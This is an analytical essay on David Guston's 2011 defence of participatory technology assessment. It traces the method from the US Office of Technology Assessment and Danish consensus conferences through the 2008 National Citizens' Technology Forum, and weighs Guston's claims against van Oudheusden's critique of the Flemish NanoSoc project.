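# David H. Guston's 2011 Defence of Participatory Technology Assessment

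## How lay citizens came to assess technology, 1972 to 2007

In *Participating Despite Questions* (2011), a seven-page commentary in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, the American political scientist David H. Guston defended participatory technology assessment, in which lay citizens study a technology, discuss it and give their judgement. Guston was replying to Michiel van Oudheusden, who had examined a Flemish project on nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms) and come away doubtful about what "participation" in such projects means. Guston granted that public deliberation on emerging technologies faces real difficulties, but he thought its organisers had reason to be more confident. His evidence came from the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which his research centre ran at six sites in the United States in March 2008. He argued that no other form of public engagement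 combines intensive and extensive qualities (roughly, depth of study by each participant and breadth across people and places) as the forum did. Participants learned a good deal and changed their opinions. He added that organisers can design such exercises with outcomes in mind, especially if learning counts as an outcome. Guston had been studying what should count as an outcome since the 1990s.

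### The Office of Technology Assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform decisions about it. In 1972 the US Congress created the first national institution for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which operated from 1974 until Congress closed it in 1995. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) quotes the office's charter, which called for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Staff analysts wrote the reports for Congress, with advice from panels of technical experts and interest-group representatives. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) reports that the office produced 20 to 30 assessments a year on a budget of about $31 million, and that a typical report took two years.

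Sclove considered the reports rigorous and good value for money. His main complaint was about values. Analysts have to decide which effects of a technology matter and by what criteria to judge them, and technical knowledge can't settle that. One of his examples is the typhoid that spread through American cities in the late nineteenth century, when sewage contaminated the drinking water. State governments set up regional authorities to run water and sewage. Public health improved dramatically, but towns lost control over decisions they had once made. An assessment would miss that loss if it covered only health and cost because nobody involved thought local self-government worth counting.

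Sclove doubted that putting experts who disagree on the same panel was a sufficient remedy. Such experts still tend to be well educated and affluent, and they share an interest in research funding. They also have a motive, usually unconscious, to play down ethical questions, because they have no more authority on them than anyone else. A changed view of technology also encouraged wider participation. *Uncertainty and Participatory Democracy* describes how people increasingly saw technology as shaped by social as well as technical forces, which makes its direction a matter of choice.

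Sclove had a stake in the question, since he founded the Loka Institute, which campaigns for public participation in science, and initiated the first American citizens' panel. But Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, agreed with him that although the OTA occasionally tried to widen participation, it never managed to involve the lay public regularly.

### The Danish consensus conference

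The best-known method for involving lay citizens is based on an American one. In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health began holding "consensus development conferences", at which medical experts tried to settle disputed questions, starting with breast cancer screening. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament had established to assess technologies and encourage public debate, adapted the format by giving lay citizens the experts' role and broadening the subject to technology in general.

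As Sclove describes the procedure, the board first picks a topic that is socially contentious and relevant to upcoming parliamentary business. The topic should be wider than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. A steering committee oversees the work. Its members have varied interests and might include an academic, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group. The board then advertises in newspapers or writes to about 2,000 randomly chosen people. Anyone interested sends a one-page letter. The board receives 100 to 200 replies and selects about 15 people who roughly mirror the adult population and have no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it. They are not a statistical sample, since they all chose to apply.

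The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. At the first, with a neutral facilitator, members discuss a background paper that the steering committee has vetted, and they begin drafting questions. The board then assembles experts to fit those questions, which gives the lay members a say in what the experts talk about. At the second weekend, the panel reads more and sharpens its questions, which the experts answer in advance in plain language.

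A four-day public forum follows in the parliament building, with members of parliament in the audience. On the first day each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second day the lay panel cross-examines the experts, who then leave. The panel spends the rest of that day and all of the third writing a report, usually 15 to 30 pages long, that sets out where its members agree and where they still differ. On the last morning the experts may correct clear factual errors but not comment on the substance. The panel then presents its report at a national press conference in the same building.

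The report is only advisory, but Sclove credits conferences of the late 1980s with influencing parliament to limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance, to keep genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and to ban food irradiation for everything except dry spices. He also cites a 1991 European Commission study in which Danes were more likely than citizens elsewhere to understand and support their country's biotechnology policy. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the board had also paid for hundreds of local debates on biotechnology and Denmark differs from its neighbours in many other ways.

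By 1998 organisers had held more than 20 consensus conferences around the world. The wider record was less encouraging than the Danish one. Ornetzeder and Kastenhofer (2012), in *Old problems, new directions and upcoming requirements in participatory technology assessment*, note that supporters had expected participation to enrich debate, make decisions more legitimate and win acceptance for technologies, but that in practice it had struggled to do all three. They add that the influence of these exercises depends heavily on the political institutions around them. The Danish board worked for a parliament, while the Americans who first copied its method had no such sponsor.

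### The first American panel and Guston's evaluation

The Citizens' Panel on Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy met at Tufts University, near Boston, from 2 to 4 April 1997, some 18 months after the OTA closed. The panel cost about $64,000, and its sponsors included a Tufts education programme, the Loka Institute and the National Science Foundation. Student volunteers rang roughly 1,000 random telephone numbers, which filled nine of the fifteen places. The organisers found the other six panellists through posters and community groups, to get the mix of race, age, education and computer experience they wanted. Six of the fifteen had never used the Internet. After two preparatory weekends, the panel questioned sixteen experts and wrote a four-page statement. It called for privacy protection on the Internet, community involvement in telecommunications policy, and the return of a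 share of high-tech corporate earnings to communities and non-profit groups, according to IIED, a research institute for environment and development.

The organisers had not raised enough money to evaluate the event, so Guston, then at Rutgers University, volunteered his graduate seminar to do it. He wanted to find out what a future sponsor could expect to get for their effort. Seven to nine months after the panel, his students interviewed 37 people by telephone, including 14 of the 15 panellists and nearly all the experts and steering committee members. Guston presented the results as a conference paper in 1998 and published them in the journal *Science, Technology and Human Values* in 1999.

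Guston looked for four kinds of impact. Two were standard in the study of policy analysis:

- "Actual impact" meant a change in a law, a budget, a regulation or another authoritative public decision.
- "Impact on general thinking" meant a change in the agendas, vocabulary or framing of problems among policy elites.

He added two that concerned learning:

- "Training of knowledgeable personnel" covered what the experts and organisers learned.
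- "Interaction with lay-knowledge" covered what the panellists, and the public beyond them, learned.

Learning could be about telecommunications, about how citizens can take part in policy, or about oneself.

Nobody Guston interviewed could name any actual impact of the panel. The organisers had mainly wanted to find out whether the format would work in the United States. The panellists were briefed on pending legislation but chose to discuss other things. Congressional staff found the report too broad, and also too late because Congress had already passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The panel also had very few links to people who could act on its advice.

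General thinking about telecommunications did not change either. The method itself attracted modest interest. One steering committee member briefed three government agencies about the panel, and in March 1998 students at McMaster University in Canada ran a small version of it to consider whether the university should require every student to own a laptop. Two foundations discussed further panels, but no funding followed.

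The evidence for learning was better. Of the 20 experts and organisers interviewed, only three said they had learned anything about telecommunications, while eleven said they had learned something about citizen participation, mostly that ordinary people can reason well about technical policy. Many of them had already believed this, as Guston noted, so it is hard to tell whether they learned it from the panel or had it confirmed. Of the 14 panellists, nine said they had learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications, and nine had learned about the policy process and the citizen's part in it. All 14 had followed the subject in the news since, and ten had advised family, friends or neighbours about it. Only four felt more able to influence public policy, though one committee member had "no doubt" that the panel had empowered them.

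The numbers are small and rest on what people remembered and chose to report months later. Guston had no comparison group and no test of participants' knowledge before and after the event. Project staff also admitted that their selection had probably favoured civic-minded people, who might have followed the news anyway. The finding of no policy impact is better supported, because even the people with the most reason to claim an impact did not claim one.

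Guston judged the panel a success as a demonstration, but he wrote that once organisers had proved the concept, carrying on without working for influence would be "a cruel hoax on the participants". He wanted future panels to have prominent national sponsors, narrower topics and reports that arrived in time for a decision. So well before 2011 he counted learning as a result in its own right, but he did not think it was enough on its own to justify further panels.

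### Nanotechnology and the Arizona centre

In 2002 Guston and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz proposed a different way for citizens to influence technology. Assessment that advises a legislature usually starts after researchers have settled the technology's direction, so Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work alongside laboratories from the outset. They called this real-time technology assessment and took as their example nanotechnology, which was then receiving more than $400 million a year from the federal government. Assessors would draft a scenario of a technology's effects, and scientists and lay people would discuss it and produce alternatives. The assessors would then watch whether the scientists made different research choices as a result. To track results, Guston and Sarewitz used Guston's categories from the Boston study and added the laboratory as a place where public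 views might have an effect. They foresaw that people might find early discussions too abstract to bother with, since few get excited or upset about a technology before it reaches the market.

Congress soon gave such work a legal footing. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) called for the programme to hold regular discussions with the public, through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences, "as appropriate". According to the blog Technopolis (2004), the House of Representatives had included citizens' panels in its bill, critics objected that earlier attempts at participation had not worked, and the Senate reportedly cut the language before the final Act restored some of it. The surviving language was fairly weak, because "as appropriate" leaves officials much discretion and the body overseeing the programme need only take the public's suggestions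 "into consideration". The same part of the Act names, as societal concerns that deserve attention, the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The first of these was close to the subject that Guston's centre would put before citizens in 2008.

The Act also required the large federally funded nanotechnology centres to address societal questions, and in 2004 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for a centre devoted to them. Guston recounts in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) that the foundation had planned to spend about $13 million on one centre but split the award instead. Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010 and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million. Guston, who had moved from Rutgers, led the Arizona centre, the Center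 for Nanotechnology in Society (CNS-ASU). Its *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009* (2009) lists work at nine universities. The affiliated graduate researchers it names include van Oudheusden, then at Antwerp University, whose criticism Guston answered in 2011.

The centre's guiding idea was anticipatory governance, which Guston defines as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. "Governance" here is broader than government and covers the options between leaving a technology alone and banning it, including codes of conduct, technical standards, liability rules and choices made in the laboratory. "Anticipatory" means preparing for several plausible futures, not predicting one. The work has three parts: foresight, which develops scenarios of those futures; engagement, which brings the public into deliberation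 about them; and integration, which has social scientists work with natural scientists and engineers. Guston insists on doing all three together, which he calls "ensemble-ization", because citizens need scenarios to deliberate about and researchers need to know what citizens value. The National Citizens' Technology Forum was the centre's most ambitious engagement project.

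## The 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum and its results

Guston's centre ran the forum with partners at North Carolina State University. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to extend people's abilities, for example with implants that link a brain to a computer. Patrick Hamlett of North Carolina State coordinated the forum, and his colleague Michael Cobb, a political scientist, ran its questionnaires. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reports the overall results, and *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) analyses the questionnaires in more detail. Most of the figures therefore come from people who ran the event. Researchers at the Madison site published a more critical account.

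### How the forum worked

The organisers adapted the Danish consensus conference to a large country by running several panels at once and connecting them over the Internet. The panels met in Tempe (Arizona), Berkeley (California), Golden (Colorado), Atlanta (Georgia), Durham (New Hampshire) and Madison (Wisconsin).

Before the first meeting, each participant received a 61-page background document, which included some fictional scenes of the future. Researchers at the Arizona centre wrote it. Two outsiders, one from the Danish Board of Technology and one from a nanotechnology project at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, checked that it was accurate and balanced. Participants also filled in a long online questionnaire about their knowledge, their opinions and their attitude to politics.

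Each panel then met for a weekend with local facilitators to discuss the document and raise concerns. Over the following weeks, all six panels joined nine two-hour moderated text chats online. In these sessions, participants agreed on questions and put them to five academic experts, whose fields included brain implants, medical regulation and bioethics. Because so many people were online, only some could type in any one session while the others watched.

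The panels met in person again for a final weekend. Each wrote a report containing recommendations that all its members could accept. The organisers did not try to merge the six reports into a national one. Participants then completed a second questionnaire, which repeated questions from the first. The whole process took them more than 40 hours.

### Who took part

The organisers advertised in newspapers and online and offered $500 to everyone who completed the forum. They received 352 applications. *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) reports that some sites had more than 70 applicants to choose from, while others had so few that they accepted everyone.

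The people selected were close to the national population in sex, race and median age, although only 7% were Hispanic, compared with 15% nationally. They differed much more in education and politics. Graduate school had been attended by 31%, compared with 9% of Americans. Only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% nationally, and 14% called themselves conservative, compared with 36%. The organisers had tried and failed to attract more applicants who weren't Democrats. This skew may have affected the recommendations, since American conservatives tend to be warier of regulation and public provision than liberals.

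Cobb thought the participants knew about as little about nanotechnology as most Americans, because 58% had heard "nothing" or "just a little" about it. But Powell and colleagues put the equivalent figure for the public at about 80%. They also found that 14 of the people selected said they worked for a business involved with the technologies, although the organisers had meant to exclude anyone who did.

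Published counts of the participants differ because they refer to different stages. The organisers selected 89 people, all of whom completed the first questionnaire. Four never came, which left 85 at the first meeting by Cobb's count, though Powell and colleagues give 86. The organisers' report gives 74, the number who finished. Twelve of Cobb's 85 did not complete the second questionnaire, so he could compare at most 73 people before and after, and fewer on some questions. Those 12 were mostly white and tended to be richer and better educated than the rest, so the remaining group was slightly more representative than the one that started.

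### What the six panels recommended

Hamlett and colleagues compared the six reports and counted how many raised each concern:

| Panels | Shared concerns and recommendations |
|---|---|
| All six | Effective regulation; better public information, including more citizens' panels and teaching in schools |
| Five | Fair access to enhancements; treating disease before enhancing healthy people; safety monitoring and international standards; public and private investment |
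| Four | A formal role for ethicists; protection of privacy; whether health insurers should have to pay |
| Three | Military or terrorist use; environmental damage; the right to refuse enhancement |

Some panels wanted a new regulatory agency, and others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator. Agreement among six panels in different regions is some evidence that the concerns were not local, but it is weaker evidence because the panels had all read the same document and heard each other's views online.

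In the second questionnaire, 81% of participants said they personally endorsed almost every major point in their panel's report, and only 3% objected to many of them.

### What participants learned

Cobb measured knowledge with six multiple-choice questions. The average number of correct answers rose from 3.97 to 5.27. Since a correct answer may be a lucky guess, he also asked people how confident they were in each answer and calculated a second score. A correct answer earned two points if the person was very confident, one if less confident, and none if it was a guess. A confident wrong answer lost a point. Scores could range from -6 to +12, and the average rose from 3.72 to 8.96.

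The second result mixes learning with confidence, which can make it look more impressive than the first. Someone who guessed four answers correctly the first time and gave the same answers with great confidence the second time would gain eight points without getting any more questions right. The questions were also fairly basic, and several asked for the meaning of a term, such as "nanoscience" or "transhumanist" (a supporter of using technology to transcend human limits).

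Participants knew more at the end, but the study's design can't show how much of the gain came from deliberation, the exchange of reasons with other people. Cobb had no control group of similar people who didn't take part. He noted that participants might have prepared because they knew the forum was coming, or talked about the subject with friends. He also didn't compare the forum with a cheaper format, such as having people read the background document on their own, which might have taught them as much. He concluded that it was "not clear that deliberation is necessary" to get results like these.

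### How opinions changed

The share of participants with no opinion on whether the risks of using nanotechnology for human enhancement outweighed the benefits fell from 55% before the forum to 3% afterwards. As participants learned about the technology, opinion grew on both sides. The share who expected more benefit than risk doubled from 23% to 46%, and the share who expected more risk than benefit rose from 6% to 28%.

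Cobb asked participants about five hypothetical applications. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%, while opposition to the other four grew. It rose from 30% to 51% for implants that send information from one brain to another, and from 14% to 36% for bionic eyes that can zoom in on distant objects. Participants seem to have distinguished medicine from enhancement, as Americans do in ordinary opinion polls.

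Cobb tested whether knowledge drove these changes, as supporters of deliberation would expect, and found that neither knowledge score explained people's opinions or how far they changed. His questions may have covered the wrong facts, since knowing what "nanoscience" means doesn't give people a reason to oppose bionic eyes. Alternatively, people may have changed their minds because of values or what other participants said. The results don't show which explanation is right. They show that the same group of people learned and changed their opinions, but not that one caused the other.

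### The insurance question

One of the larger changes that Hamlett and colleagues reported depends on how they treated people who were undecided. They wrote that 74% of participants thought medical insurers should pay for most enhancements before the forum, and only 55% thought so afterwards. That looks like a collapse in support for insurance. Cobb's table for the same question includes the people who were unsure:

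| Who should pay? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical insurers | 40% | 38% |
| Individuals | 14% | 32% |
| Unsure | 46% | 30% |

Support for insurers hardly changed. The first pair of figures appears only if one drops the "unsure" row and calculates the insurers' share of the remaining answers:

- Before: 40 ÷ (40 + 14) = 74%
- After: 38 ÷ (38 + 32) = 54%, which the organisers' report gives as 55%

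Support for individual payment rose 18 points, while the undecided share fell 16 and support for payment by insurers fell 2. The simplest reading is that people who had been unsure came to favour individual payment, although these totals can't show who changed their minds.

The organisers' figures on hope have the same problem. They reported that 98% of participants felt hopeful about the technologies both before and after the forum, but about a third of participants had said at the start that they had no feelings either way. When Powell and colleagues counted everyone outside the Madison panel, the hopeful share rose from 65% to 94% and the worried share from 40% to 80%.

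### The test for polarization cascades

Critics of deliberation, notably the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, warn that group discussion can make opinion worse. In what they call a polarization cascade, people in the minority adopt the majority's view because of social pressure and the number of arguments on that side, rather than because the arguments are better. The group ends up further towards the view most of its members started with.

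Cobb looked for two signs of a cascade in each panel. The panel's average opinion would move further in the direction it already leaned, and its members' opinions would become more alike. He used three questions with answers scored from 1 to 3, so 2 was neutral. A panel that began at 2.3 on risks and benefits leaned towards benefits. A cascade would push it closer to 3 and narrow the spread of answers.

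He found little sign of either. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona panel moved as predicted, from 2.1 to 2.3, while Colorado's crossed the midpoint in the opposite direction. On worry, all six panels started on the unworried side, and only Wisconsin's moved further that way. Four panels that started out hopeful became more hopeful, but none of these changes was statistically significant. On each question, opinions became more alike in only a minority of panels.

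Cobb's conclusion that he could rule out social pressure as the reason for the changes in opinion is too strong. His comparisons involved 6 to 14 people per site, and some used answers from even fewer. In groups that small, only a very large shift would be statistically significant. Berkeley's panel had the biggest change in worry, from 1.3 to 2.3, but only three of its members had expressed a feeling both times. More than half of all participants began with no opinion on risks and benefits, so the "majority" at the start was often a majority of only a few people. Those without opinions may also have been the easiest to sway, but comparing the same people's answers before and after leaves them out. Cobb did look at people who formed a view on worry and hope late, and he found a similar pattern.

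The test also can't show why a panel's views shifted. As Cobb acknowledged, a panel might move towards its majority because the majority was right. He did not analyse what people said in the discussions. He also pointed out that the topic was unfamiliar, and that people with no strong views put little pressure on each other. A forum on a more contentious topic, such as stem cell research, might have gone differently.

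### What participants thought of the discussions

In *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011) studied the discussions more directly. They observed the Madison panel and the online sessions, read the online transcripts, and drew on interviews with all 14 Madison participants before and after the forum. One recording went missing, leaving 13 sets of answers to analyse.

All 13 had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings, and most credited the facilitators. A few admitted to holding back to avoid conflict or because they thought it was too late to reopen an issue. The agreement in the Madison report may therefore conceal some disagreement.

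They were much less happy with the online sessions, where only five said without qualification that they had felt heard and comfortable. They described the chat as chaotic and felt they had no say in how it ran. When the interviewers asked whether anyone had dominated, one panellist replied that nobody could have, because "there was no conversation as far as I was concerned". Participants elsewhere seem to have shared this dislike. Across all six sites, the share who preferred meeting in person to online or mixed discussion rose from 33% before the forum to 70% after it.

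A more serious complaint concerned the agenda. In the second and third online sessions, participants from all the sites posted more than 40 questions or comments about environmental, health and safety risks. They asked, for example, how nanoparticles might affect factory workers and where the waste would go. The moderators repeatedly told them that these matters were off topic because the forum was about human enhancement, not nanotechnology products already on sale. One Tempe participant, a Native American, asked how her people could be heard if they did not want nanotechnology in their hospitals. She feared that pollution would ruin the land where they grow traditional medicines, and she later wrote that she was giving up trying to explain.

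Powell and colleagues accepted that moderators have to keep a discussion focused, but they thought this limit was arbitrary. They asked the national organisers to explain it and got no reply. This weakens the organisers' statement that panellists had "significant control" over which issues to address. Three of the six final reports still raised environmental damage.

The interviews are also limited because they cover only one panel, which was better educated and more enthusiastic about the technologies than the others. The interviewers had also facilitated the Madison meetings, so panellists may have judged those meetings more favourably than the online sessions, which strangers ran. The transcripts are better evidence on the environmental questions because they record what people at every site typed.

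Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), who had helped run the Berkeley panel as graduate assistants, judged the forum more favourably in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*. They called the forum a "proof-of-concept", because it showed that a consensus conference could work across three time zones and fit American political norms. They also took it as further evidence that lay citizens can make useful recommendations on highly technical subjects if they have good information and a well-run discussion. In their view, the discussions came close to theorists' standards for democratic debate.

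According to Powell and colleagues, however, that last judgement rested on the panels' written reports. A well-reasoned report is good evidence that a panel could reach sensible conclusions but poor evidence of how freely people could raise their concerns along the way, so the transcripts deserve more weight on that question.

### Confidence without influence

Cobb also measured two kinds of political efficacy. Internal efficacy is a person's sense of being competent in politics, which he measured by asking how far participants agreed with four statements, such as "I consider myself well qualified to participate in politics". External efficacy is a person's belief that the political system will respond to people like them, which he measured with two statements, such as "People like me don't have any say [in] what the government does".

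Internal efficacy, participants' confidence in their ability to take part in politics, rose from 14.51 to 15.26 on a scale from 4 to 20. External efficacy, their belief that taking part would make a difference, fell from 6.78 to 6.6 on a scale from 2 to 10. Both changes were small but statistically significant.

In interviews, only one of the 13 Madison panellists expected the panel's report to have an impact. Five expected none, and seven were unsure or merely hopeful. Most saw the forum mainly as a research project, which is how the organisers had advertised it. One said the panel had been "more of an experiment than anything else". Even so, nobody refused outright to take part in another such event, though five attached conditions.

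Their doubts were reasonable, because no legislature or agency had commissioned the forum and the organisers had promised only to circulate the reports as widely as they could. In March 2009 several organisers briefed the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus, a group of members of Congress interested in the field. As far as Powell and colleagues knew, the organisers never assessed whether the reports affected policy. Cobb thought the lack of a link to decision-makers had probably caused the fall in external efficacy. He urged future organisers to secure a real connection to policy, because without one they risked undoing the confidence that people had gained by taking part.

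## The 2011 exchange between van Oudheusden and Guston

In 2011 *Science and Engineering Ethics* printed van Oudheusden's *Questioning "Participation"* and Guston's commentary one after the other, in a special issue on scholars who work with the public. Guston was writing about a forum of lay citizens that had run mostly as planned. Van Oudheusden's paper was about a project in which scientists, social scientists and citizens were supposed to shape research together, and he had watched them disagree about what that meant.

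### The Flemish project

Nanotechnologies for Tomorrow's Society, or NanoSoc, began in 2006 in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium. Van Oudheusden (2014) describes its background in a later article, *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* Flemish policymakers, companies and research directors had called for new kinds of collaboration that would encourage innovation and win it broad public support. Social scientists ran the project, which was unusual for the regional agency that funded it. They recruited nanotechnologists at two research institutes. They also borrowed from several existing methods, including Guston and Sarewitz's real-time technology assessment, so Guston was answering criticism of a project that drew partly on his own ideas.

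The organisers asked participants which developments in nanotechnology were likely or possible, and then which were desirable. They hoped the two institutes would use the answers when planning research. Their guiding idea, which they called "co-responsibility", was that the people who develop a technology and the people who will live with it should each take account of the other's needs.

Van Oudheusden and Laurent (2013), in *Shifting and Deepening Engagements*, describe how this worked in practice. In 2007 the organisers ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which nanoscientists, other experts and citizens wrote short stories about life in a "smart environment". Most of the stories featured independent consumers who used intelligent fridges, electronic luggage labels and similar gadgets to save time and avoid frustration. The writers overlooked why people are short of time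 and whether the gadgets might make them anxious. A professional actor and three citizens' panels of fifteen people then performed scenes from these futures, and the panels discussed the scenes and the values in them.

The social scientists disagreed about how to analyse what the panellists said. One option was to sort their values under four general moral principles, but van Oudheusden thought this would lose too much and preferred to study how people reasoned. For example, one panellist thought that depending on technology lets people act independently but also stops them from making conscious decisions without it. Sorting that remark under "autonomy" would leave out the contrast between these two effects.

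Van Oudheusden had joined NanoSoc as a researcher who ran workshops and wrote reports. He later won a separate grant and switched to observing the project. He knew the project first-hand, but he had also taken sides in its arguments about method before he published his criticism.

### Van Oudheusden's criticism

In the 2011 article, van Oudheusden examined how people talked about the project at its outset. He found that nanotechnologists and organisers each described "the public" in ways that suited their own perspective. According to his 2014 account, many of those involved assumed that the public lacked scientific facts and needed educating, which scholars call the deficit view. The main contrast was with researchers in participatory technology assessment, who usually treat lay people as credible contributors with knowledge of their own.

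These views imply different projects. If the public is ignorant, participation means teaching people, and a successful project leaves them better informed and perhaps more accepting. If the public knows things that scientists don't, scientists have to listen and may have to change their plans. The nanoscientists and industry representatives saw NanoSoc mainly as a way to influence policy, while the organisers often said that exploring one another's views mattered more than any result.

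Van Oudheusden objected to the organisers' failure to take up this kind of disagreement, not to the disagreement itself. They kept appealing to everyone to cooperate, and later acknowledged that the appeals had not worked. In *Contesting co-inquiry*, van Oudheusden and de Zutter (2012) found that the project's social scientists, ethicists and nanotechnologists routinely pressed one another to contribute while avoiding the first move in an argument themselves. They reversed roles or passed responsibility to someone else, and some resisted taking part on the organisers' terms.

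His doubts about consensus follow from this. By consensus he meant the ideal of reconciling different perspectives until everyone has a shared plan they can identify with, not a unanimous vote. An organiser committed to that ideal has a reason to smooth over differences, which tends to favour whoever had most say in the plan. In the 2011 article, as van Oudheusden and Laurent quote it, he warned that researchers may be "too preoccupied with accommodating various perspectives" to explore new ones. He did not reject participation, but he thought organisers had to acknowledge competing interests if they wanted "genuine mutual learning".

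Van Oudheusden's evidence comes from one project, NanoSoc, and partly from his own meeting notes. It is good evidence that appeals to cooperation can fail, but it can't show how often they do. The failure may also have had another cause. NanoSoc's organisers asked working scientists to reconsider their research plans but couldn't make them do it, so the scientists might have been evasive whatever the organisers believed about consensus. Nobody formally studied the project's effects afterwards, but van Oudheusden judged that it had no tangible influence on strategic decisions at either institute.

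### Guston's reply

Guston summarizes his reply as five claims in the abstract of his commentary. They can serve as tests of whether a participatory assessment has succeeded, and he applies them to the 2008 forum.

He first claims that participatory technology assessment combines intensive and extensive qualities as no other form of engagement does. An opinion poll may reach thousands of people for a few minutes each, while a consensus conference occupies a handful of people for days. The forum asked for a days-long commitment from people in six states. Selin (2011), a colleague of Guston's in Arizona, also describes the forum as intensive and extensive in *Negotiating Plausibility*.

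This description is fair if "extensive" refers to geography. The participants were too few, and too heavily Democratic, to represent the country. The two qualities also conflicted, since participants least liked the online sessions that connected the panels.

Guston next claims that this combination "led to" significant learning and opinion change. Participants did learn, and many changed their minds, but the forum had no comparison group to support a causal claim. It is also unclear why opinion change should count in a forum's favour, since people can change their minds for bad reasons, and keeping the same view after close study is not a failure.

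Guston is more cautious about the quality of the deliberation, writing only that it "can be characterized as" high. Philbrick and Barandiaran's favourable account supports this claim, and Cobb's finding no polarization cascades supports it weakly. The moderators' refusal to discuss environmental risks counts against it. That refusal is also the kind of evidence most relevant to van Oudheusden's complaint, because people can reason well within an agenda they had no part in setting.

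Guston had a stake in these judgements because he was defending his own project. He directed the centre that ran the forum and co-wrote its report. All three studies of the forum in his reference list are by people who helped run it, and the article's only note cites a personal communication from Philbrick. He omits the more critical study that Powell and colleagues published in 2010. None of this makes his claims wrong, and van Oudheusden was an insider too, though he was criticising a project he had worked on.

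A bigger difficulty is that the two events were very different. The struggles van Oudheusden described were largely among nanotechnologists, ethicists and social scientists who had to make decisions together. The forum's experts only answered questions. They did not have to make decisions together, and nobody asked them to change their research. So the forum could go well for its lay participants without showing that NanoSoc's problems were avoidable.

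### Knowledge about the future

Guston's fourth claim is that people will always contest the quality of "anticipatory knowledge", meaning claims about what a technology may do in future. Selin's article explains that this is because nobody can be sure of a technology's effects until people have adopted it, and by then laws, markets and habits make it hard to change. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge. If the public is to have a say early on, people have to discuss claims that can't yet be established as fact.

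Selin worked on NanoFutures, a project at the Arizona centre that tried to make such discussions less speculative. The team began by writing ten short "scenes", each describing a future product in the style of technical sales literature. The ideas for the scenes came from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and the team left out the social consequences so that readers could supply their own.

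They then asked scientists and engineers at Arizona State University whether each product could work and what research it would need. The scientists also suggested search terms, which colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran through 4,700 publications to see whether anyone was doing related work. Six scenes remained at the end:

- printed tissue for building new organs
- a brain chip that feeds in information while the user rests
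- DNA analysis of sewage to screen whole populations
- a device that detects disease before symptoms appear
- bionic eyes that magnify and see in the dark
- a prison without bars, where a drug already in prisoners' bodies immobilises them if they cross a boundary

The checking changed the scenes. The single brain chip became a network of chips because scientists don't know enough about how the brain processes memory. Another scene featured tattoos in magnetic ink that the wearer could rearrange with small electromagnets. An engineer used the equations to show that the magnets would drag the ink out of the skin instead of moving it sideways. The team dropped the scene, and the engineer worked out how to make a removable tattoo instead.

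Experts can sometimes rule out a future, though they can't prove that one will happen. A scene that passed was consistent with current science, but that is weak evidence about whether anyone will build or want the product. The people who checked the scenes were also not a representative sample of scientists. A mass mailing had failed, and most of those who came already knew the centre or had worked on science policy.

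Selin openly acknowledged the influence this gave her team. By choosing one scene over another, she wrote, "we have already directed the conversation". She also recognised that presenting the future as a set of products frames it commercially, much as van Oudheusden had noticed in the Flemish stories about smart fridges. She saw a risk that talking about the future would distract people from problems better discussed in the present, such as toxicity and fair access. The forum's moderators did something similar when they ruled out products already on sale. In a commentary on her article, von Schomberg (2011), *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, added that good policy also depends on identifying the social problems that scientists implicitly assume they are solving.

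NanoFutures was separate from the forum, and its website opened two months later, in May 2008. But the forum's questionnaire asked about some similar products, including bionic eyes, and the team invited forum participants to use the site. Visitors to the site could criticise the scenes, add social detail or write their own, whereas the forum's participants received a finished background document from the centre.

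Guston's fourth claim is correct, but it supports van Oudheusden's position at least as much as his own. If people have no neutral account of the future to deliberate about, it matters a great deal who writes the account they are given.

### Who sets the terms

Guston's last claim is that organisers can design participatory assessments with outcomes in mind, especially if learning counts as an outcome. Van Oudheusden's complaint was about who decides, earlier in the process, what participation is for and what people may discuss. Good results don't obviously answer that complaint, since people can learn a lot about a topic while being prevented from raising the issue they care about most.

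The best reply comes from Leonhard Hennen, a technology assessment researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?* (2012). Hennen was answering other critics, but several of their charges resemble van Oudheusden's. He accepts that organisers can steer a result through their choice of participants, topics and moderators. He compares this to scientific fraud, which few people take as proof that peer review is useless. He argues that critics should separate poor project management from limits built into participation. On this view, the forum's moderators made an avoidable mistake.

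Hennen also points out that lay panels often reach conclusions their sponsors dislike. He cites John Dryzek and colleagues' study of seven citizens' juries and conferences on genetically modified food. In every case the lay participants wanted more precaution than scientists and industry did. The 2008 forum fits this pattern reasonably well, since opposition to most of the enhancements grew.

This is good evidence that organisers don't dictate a panel's answers, but much weaker evidence that they don't dictate the questions. A panel can turn against bionic eyes without getting the chance to discuss whether its members want nanotechnology in their hospitals.

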